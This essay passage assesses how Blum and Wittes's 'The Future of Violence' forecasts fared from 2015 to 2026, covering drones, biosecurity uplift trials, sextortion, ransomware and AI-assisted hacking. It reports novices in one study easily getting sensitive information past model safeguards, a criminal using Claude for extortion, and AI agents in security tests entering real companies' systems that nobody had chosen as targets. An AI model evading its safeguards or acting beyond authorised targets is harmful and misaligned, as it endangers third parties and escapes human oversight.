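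Relying on companies for defence also does civic harm, as Galston pointed out at Brookings. In parts of Latin America the rich hire guards and what amount to private militias, and then care less about the police on whom everyone else depends. Blum said this was "exactly right", and connected it with the vigilantism of the Israeli hackers who took revenge for OxOmar's hacking. The danger is greater with hired protection, such as Wittes bought for Lawfare or the railroads bought from Pinkerton, because it covers only those who pay for it. Safety features that the law requires in every product protect poor customers as well as rich ones.

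### Policing across borders

About six years after publication, Kathryn Urban called Blum and Wittes's political theory "unimpeachable" but had what she called a minor beef with their remedies. She thought these relied too heavily on legislation and regulation, as one might expect from a law professor and the editor of Lawfare. She wanted to know what existing agencies could do, including the military's Cyber Command, the Treasury's financial crimes unit and BioWatch, a Homeland Security programme. She also wanted Blum and Wittes to explain how international policing could get beyond bodies like Interpol, which mostly connect national police forces and have little power to act themselves.

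The second complaint is substantial. In an otherwise favourable review, Pringle wrote that Blum and Wittes place "undue faith in international law and norms". They recommend more cooperation without explaining how to get a government that shelters an attacker to cooperate.

That is a little unfair to Blum, who doubted that international law could settle a case like OxOmar's and expected powerful states to act alone more often. One of her examples was American law on foreign bribery. American firms complained that French competitors could pay bribes and deduct them from their taxes, so Congress extended the law to almost anyone with a slight connection to the United States, such as a cheque cleared through an American bank. This is a realistic account of how rules spread, but it depends on having a market or banking system that other people need, so it would do little to stop an attacker who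 needs neither.

Austin called some of the book's options "to put it mildly, controversial", but didn't list the proposals he disagreed with. He did identify some of the difficult choices, including whether a state should be able to conscript private experts and how to reconcile surveillance with due process.

### What governments have done since

Governments have since adopted several measures similar to those Wittes and Blum proposed, though nothing suggests they got the ideas from the book.

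The European Union has gone furthest on software. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of connected products to design them securely and supply security updates. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, and most of the act's other requirements apply from December 2027. A new product liability directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law, treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not negligence, which makes the directive stricter than the standard Wittes and Blum proposed. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so it doesn't cover companies that lose money to hackers. In the United States, the Biden administration asked Congress for software liability legislation in 2023, but none had passed when it left office.

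American drone rules resemble Wittes's description of the car. In March 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration began enforcing a rule that most drones must broadcast their identity and position, much like a number plate. This helps authorities find a careless operator like the one in Marblehead. An attacker can build a drone that broadcasts nothing, so governments also need ways to stop drones in flight. Congress gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments legal authority to do this in 2018 and extended it to trained state and local police in December 2025.

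In biology, the companies that make DNA to order are the natural gatekeepers, since they can check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen. In 2024 the White House required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen their orders. The rule did not cover buyers who spent their own money, including the lone attackers Wittes and Blum feared. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy.

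The United Nations adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024 and opened it for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Governments that join must help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes and keep a contact point open around the clock. If several claim the same case, as three might have done with OxOmar, they are supposed to consult. Urban found this kind of cooperation, through liaison, inadequate, and the treaty gives no country's police the right to operate in another. Human rights groups opposed the treaty because repressive governments could use it to demand evidence against their critics.

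American law moved away from Blum and Wittes's position on phone metadata. Less than three months after the book came out, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' call records. The records stayed with the phone companies, and the government could obtain particular ones with a court's approval.

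## The predictions compared with events from 2015 to 2026

Blum and Wittes's distinctive claim in *The Future of Violence* is that small groups and individuals are acquiring powers similar to those of states. States had drones, germ laboratories and hackers long before 2015, so a drone strike by an army is poor evidence for that claim, however many people it kills. To test the predictions fairly for each technology, we need to compare what Blum and Wittes expected with what happened, and check whether the attacker was a state, an organised group or someone acting alone. The same test applies to their critics' forecasts.

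The verdicts that follow are made in hindsight. Neither Blum nor Wittes appears to have said publicly how well the book has aged. The closest thing to a retrospective is a review for American University by Urban, who found after six years that the technical parts had dated, as Blum and Wittes had warned, and that the sextortion cases now seemed "almost pedestrian".

### Drones

In July 2015, four months after publication, Wittes got an answer to the question about mounting a handgun on a drone when an 18-year-old student in Connecticut posted a video of a home-made drone firing one. Blum's forecast that Hezbollah's drones would become more harmful took longer to come true. Other armed groups' drones also became more harmful.

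| Date | Target | Attacker | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Kurdish fighters near Mosul, Iraq | Islamic State | 2 |
| August 2018 | President Maduro, Caracas | Small group of opponents | None; 7 soldiers wounded |
| January 2022 | Abu Dhabi (drones and missiles) | Houthis, from Yemen | 3 |
| October 2023 | Military academy in Homs, Syria | Unclaimed; the government blamed rebels | At least 89 |
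| January 2024 | US base in Jordan | Iranian-backed militia | 3 |
| October 2024 | Army base near Binyamina, Israel | Hezbollah | 4 |
| August 2025 | Police helicopter in Antioquia, Colombia | Guerrilla faction, according to the government | 13 |

Hezbollah and the Houthis fit poorly with a theory about ordinary people, because they control territory, run armies and get supplies from Iran. Blum told the audience at Brookings that some of Hezbollah's drones came from Iran and that the group was trying to build others itself. Mexico's drug cartels fit the theory better, because they adapt drones that anyone can buy. The Mexican army counted 5 drone bombings in 2020 and 260 in roughly the first eight months of 2023. A year later, it acknowledged that such attacks had killed some of its soldiers.

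People acting alone have done far less, and it is hard to find a case in which one of them killed anybody with an armed drone. In 2019, according to prosecutors, Jason Muzzicato of Pennsylvania used a drone to drop home-made explosives near a former girlfriend's house. Nobody was hurt, and this is about as close as real events have come to the quarrels between private people described in the book. In 2023 a British jury convicted Mohamad Al Bared, a doctoral student, of building a drone for Islamic State. In November 2024 the FBI arrested Skyler Philippi over a plan to fly explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville, and his supposed accomplices turned out to be undercover agents. Drone sightings closed Gatwick airport, near London, in December 2018 and disrupted the journeys of about 140,000 passengers, but the police never found a culprit.

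States have used drones on a much larger scale. Russia launched about 810 drones at Ukraine in one night in September 2025. United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in the war up to April 2025. Those figures exclude civilians hit by long-range drones, and soldiers, for whom drones became one of the main causes of death.

This is largely the sequence Galston predicted, in which insurgents gain an early advantage and functioning states then catch up. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, years before the armies in Ukraine did so in vast numbers. States also copy each other. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used a drone called LUCAS, which, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2026), engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed 136. Maduro's case is a clearer example of the advantage states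 hold. Plotters failed to kill him with two drones in 2018, but the United States sent forces to Caracas and captured him in January 2026.

But a state that catches up in its ability to attack may still fail to protect its people. Israel has some of the best air defences in the world, yet a Hezbollah drone got through them and hit a dining hall full of soldiers.

Blum's forecast that more states would use force across borders has proved very accurate. The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in 2020, and Israel killed the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah in 2024. In 2023, Canada accused Indian agents of involvement in a killing near Vancouver, and India denied the accusation.

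The scenario of a spider-like drone assassinating someone in the shower remains fiction. Wittes and Blum also described a version in the Wall Street Journal in which the spider might be a nosy neighbour's surveillance drone. A Chinese military university showed a mosquito-sized drone on state television in June 2025, but it was a state laboratory prototype, far from something a neighbour could own. Blum predicted that insect-sized drones would be operational by 2030, so her forecast could still come true.

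### Biology

No individual or group is publicly known to have caused mass casualties with an engineered pathogen. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory accident, but neither explanation involves a lone attacker. Urban noted that readers who picked up the book during the pandemic because of its subtitle would find little in it about preparing for a pandemic.

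Wittes wrote in 2010 that by 2025 societies would likely have to confront the power of individuals to cause epidemics. This came true if "confront" means worrying about that power and writing rules, but not if it means facing people who demonstrably have it. The book's argument depends on the second meaning, and the best evidence on whether people have this power comes from experiments testing whether AI gives novices uplift, meaning an ability to do harm that they would not otherwise have.

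In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters off, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

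Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks, a difference well within chance. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit and even some harm. Still, people with AI tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

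These results surprised the specialists. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for their paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish, against 12 per cent of the others.

Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult written and computing problems, some lasting up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information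 despite the models' safeguards. The study was smaller, the participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the test questions online. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

The trials suggest that in 2025 AI helped novices much more with knowing what to do than with doing it. Wittes's reassurance depended on the shortage of trained people, and the need for manual skill seems to have prolonged that shortage a little. The shortage may not last, because the models of December 2026 are considerably stronger than those in either trial, and a determined attacker could take more than eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect,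 and recommends running new ones about every six months.

### Sextortion and ransomware

Wittes did some of the checking on sextortion himself. For Brookings' *Sextortion* (2016), he and three colleagues searched court dockets and news stories for people who had used a computer network to extort sexual images or acts. They found 78 cases, in 29 American states and territories and three foreign jurisdictions, with at least 1,397 victims. Prosecutors' estimates suggested the true number of victims was between 3,000 and 6,500. All the perpetrators were men, and most of the victims were children. In 13 cases, prosecutors believed one offender had more than a hundred victims.

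No government agency was counting these crimes, partly because no law defined sextortion as an offence. The study's count is therefore a minimum and cannot show a trend. Just under three years later, Lawfare's *New Data on Sextortion* added 124 public cases. The steepest growth came afterwards, in sextortion for money. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of abuse, received 10,731 reports of this kind in 2022 and 26,718 in 2023. Greater awareness probably explains some of the increase. The FBI linked at least 20 suicides to such schemes between October 2021 and March 2023.

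Mijangos was one man in California who mostly wanted pornography, whereas many of the newer offenders work in loose gangs, often in West Africa, and want money, usually from teenage boys. Wittes had feared that American law might never reach offenders abroad, but Nigeria extradited two brothers whose blackmail had driven a Michigan teenager to suicide, and a federal judge sentenced each to 17 and a half years in 2024. The brothers are a small fraction of the offenders, but their case is a success for the cooperation between states that Blum recommended.

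Ransomware, which locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment, grew from a minor problem into a large criminal business. In 2015 Americans reported about $1.6 million in ransomware losses to the FBI, surely far less than the true total. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated worldwide ransom payments at $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. In 2021 an attack by a criminal gang led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the American east coast for several days. A 2024 attack on a London pathology company delayed blood tests, and the hospital trust involved later found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death.

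Lone hackers can also harm many people. Aleksanteri Kivimäki stole the records of a Finnish psychotherapy company and blackmailed thousands of its patients individually. In 2024, a court sentenced him to more than six years in prison. But the costliest single attack of the period was probably NotPetya in 2017, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage and was attributed by several governments to Russian military intelligence.

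The thesis of *The Future of Violence* holds up best on cyber attacks, because both gangs and individuals have caused serious harm from a distance. Blum's specific example holds up badly, as she had expected more from hackers acting for Hamas. When Hamas led the attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023, the killers used guns, explosives and pickup trucks, and hacking played no significant part. Money has been a much stronger motive for cyber attacks than politics.

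### AI and the shortage of skilled attackers

Neither Urban's review nor the publisher's description lists AI among the book's three main technologies. The book may still discuss AI under another heading, and Blum did worry about driverless cars. But both lists leave out the systems that matter most here, programs that can teach an unskilled attacker or carry out part of the attack.

Such a program weakens Wittes's reassuring answer that few people have both the wish to attack and the training to do it. AI could supply the training to people who already want to attack, and they may have less to lose than a scientist or engineer.

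Brian Fishman, who used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups, calls this raising the "capability floor". In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) thinks free models that run on ordinary devices will be good enough for groups that do not much care whom they hit, and expects such attacks, probably with drones, within a few years. Fishman's company sells safety services to AI firms, an interest the article acknowledges. The article also gives a reason the attacks may be delayed, which resembles Wittes's remark about unimaginative terrorists. Al-Qaeda still relied on old web forums in 2007 and took up social media in earnest only about three years later. A contributor to a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for international security scholars, counts AI, drones and 3D printers among the modern equivalents of dynamite.

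The change has already begun in hacking. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported in August 2025 that a criminal, apparently acting alone, had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. According to Small Wars Journal, in May 2026 the security company Dragos documented the first attack on water infrastructure in which the attacker used a language model. The attack took place in Mexico.

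On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

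Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026). It received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but how many can't be determined from the number of reports. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (Newsweek, December 2026).

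These reports support Blum and Wittes's expectation that attacks would become easier and more common, but they give much less information about who is attacking. Attackers who use cheap models and resold accounts are more likely to be criminals than governments, but Anthropic also caught a Chinese state group using Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025.

### A company decides who gets the weapon

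In April 2026 Anthropic judged that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release generally. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Blum and Wittes had predicted that private companies would take on more of the work of defence. In this case a company also decided who could have a dangerous capability, a decision most people would expect a government to make.

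Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice.

Restricting access is worthwhile because it gives defenders months to repair their systems, but it does not provide lasting control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimated how far the best models that anyone can download trail the leaders. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or see what its owner does with it. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by October or November 2026, though a model that was ahead of the trend might take longer to match.

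It also leaves a private firm choosing whom to protect. Jili (2026), in *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty*, asks the related question of who gets access to the most advanced AI and which institutions have the capacity to use it. Wong (2026), in *Claude Mythos Is Everyone's Problem*, wrote that in theory nothing governs such companies "other than their own morals and their investors". That was too strong even as theory. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of AI licensing, the US Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. The state could still control the company, though not a person with a downloaded model.

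During security tests in 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real companies that no person had chosen as targets. This fits nobody's framework, including the theory of many-to-many threats, which assumes a human attacker.

### How the critics did

Harper hoped in 2015 that the era of threat exaggeration was over. As a forecast of public debate, this was wrong, and the best evidence comes from Lawson, another critic of exaggeration. *The Day After 2* (2026) discusses an Axios report that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a major attack, probably on finance, the internet, power or water, which they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson calls this a script that the cybersecurity debate has followed for thirty years. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), Lawson also objects to a House Intelligence Committee report that warned of "Black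 Swan" risks from AI, and argues that similar talk of technological doom distracted Americans from al-Qaeda in the 1990s. The return of such warnings doesn't show whether they are exaggerated, and the deadline that Axios reported had not passed by December 2026.

Harper was more accurate in arguing that a greater capacity for harm need not produce equal harm. This argument fits the record of lone drone operators well and, so far, that of biology. The claim that defences closely follow dangers has a more mixed record. The British agency's statement implies that defences against most AI-assisted attacks already exist, but the figures from Japan suggest that many organisations have not put them in place.

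Galston's forecast has been the most accurate of any critic's, at least on military power. Islamic State, Galston's main example at Brookings, lost its last territory in 2019 to Kurdish-led forces with American air support. Governments have also adopted AI quickly. Small Wars Journal lists reports that the Pentagon used Claude in the raid on Maduro and that the NSA had brought in Anthropic engineers for its cyber operations. Galston also predicted that a recognisable descendant of today's system of states would still exist in a hundred years, which can't be checked until 2115.

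Ransomware is the exception. Several of the largest gangs have worked for years from Russia, a functioning state whose police and intelligence services could probably stop many of them. Russia generally leaves them alone so long as they attack foreigners. Galston mentioned governments that shelter attackers but left them out of the argument about catching up, which holds only when the state that can reach the attackers is willing to act against them.
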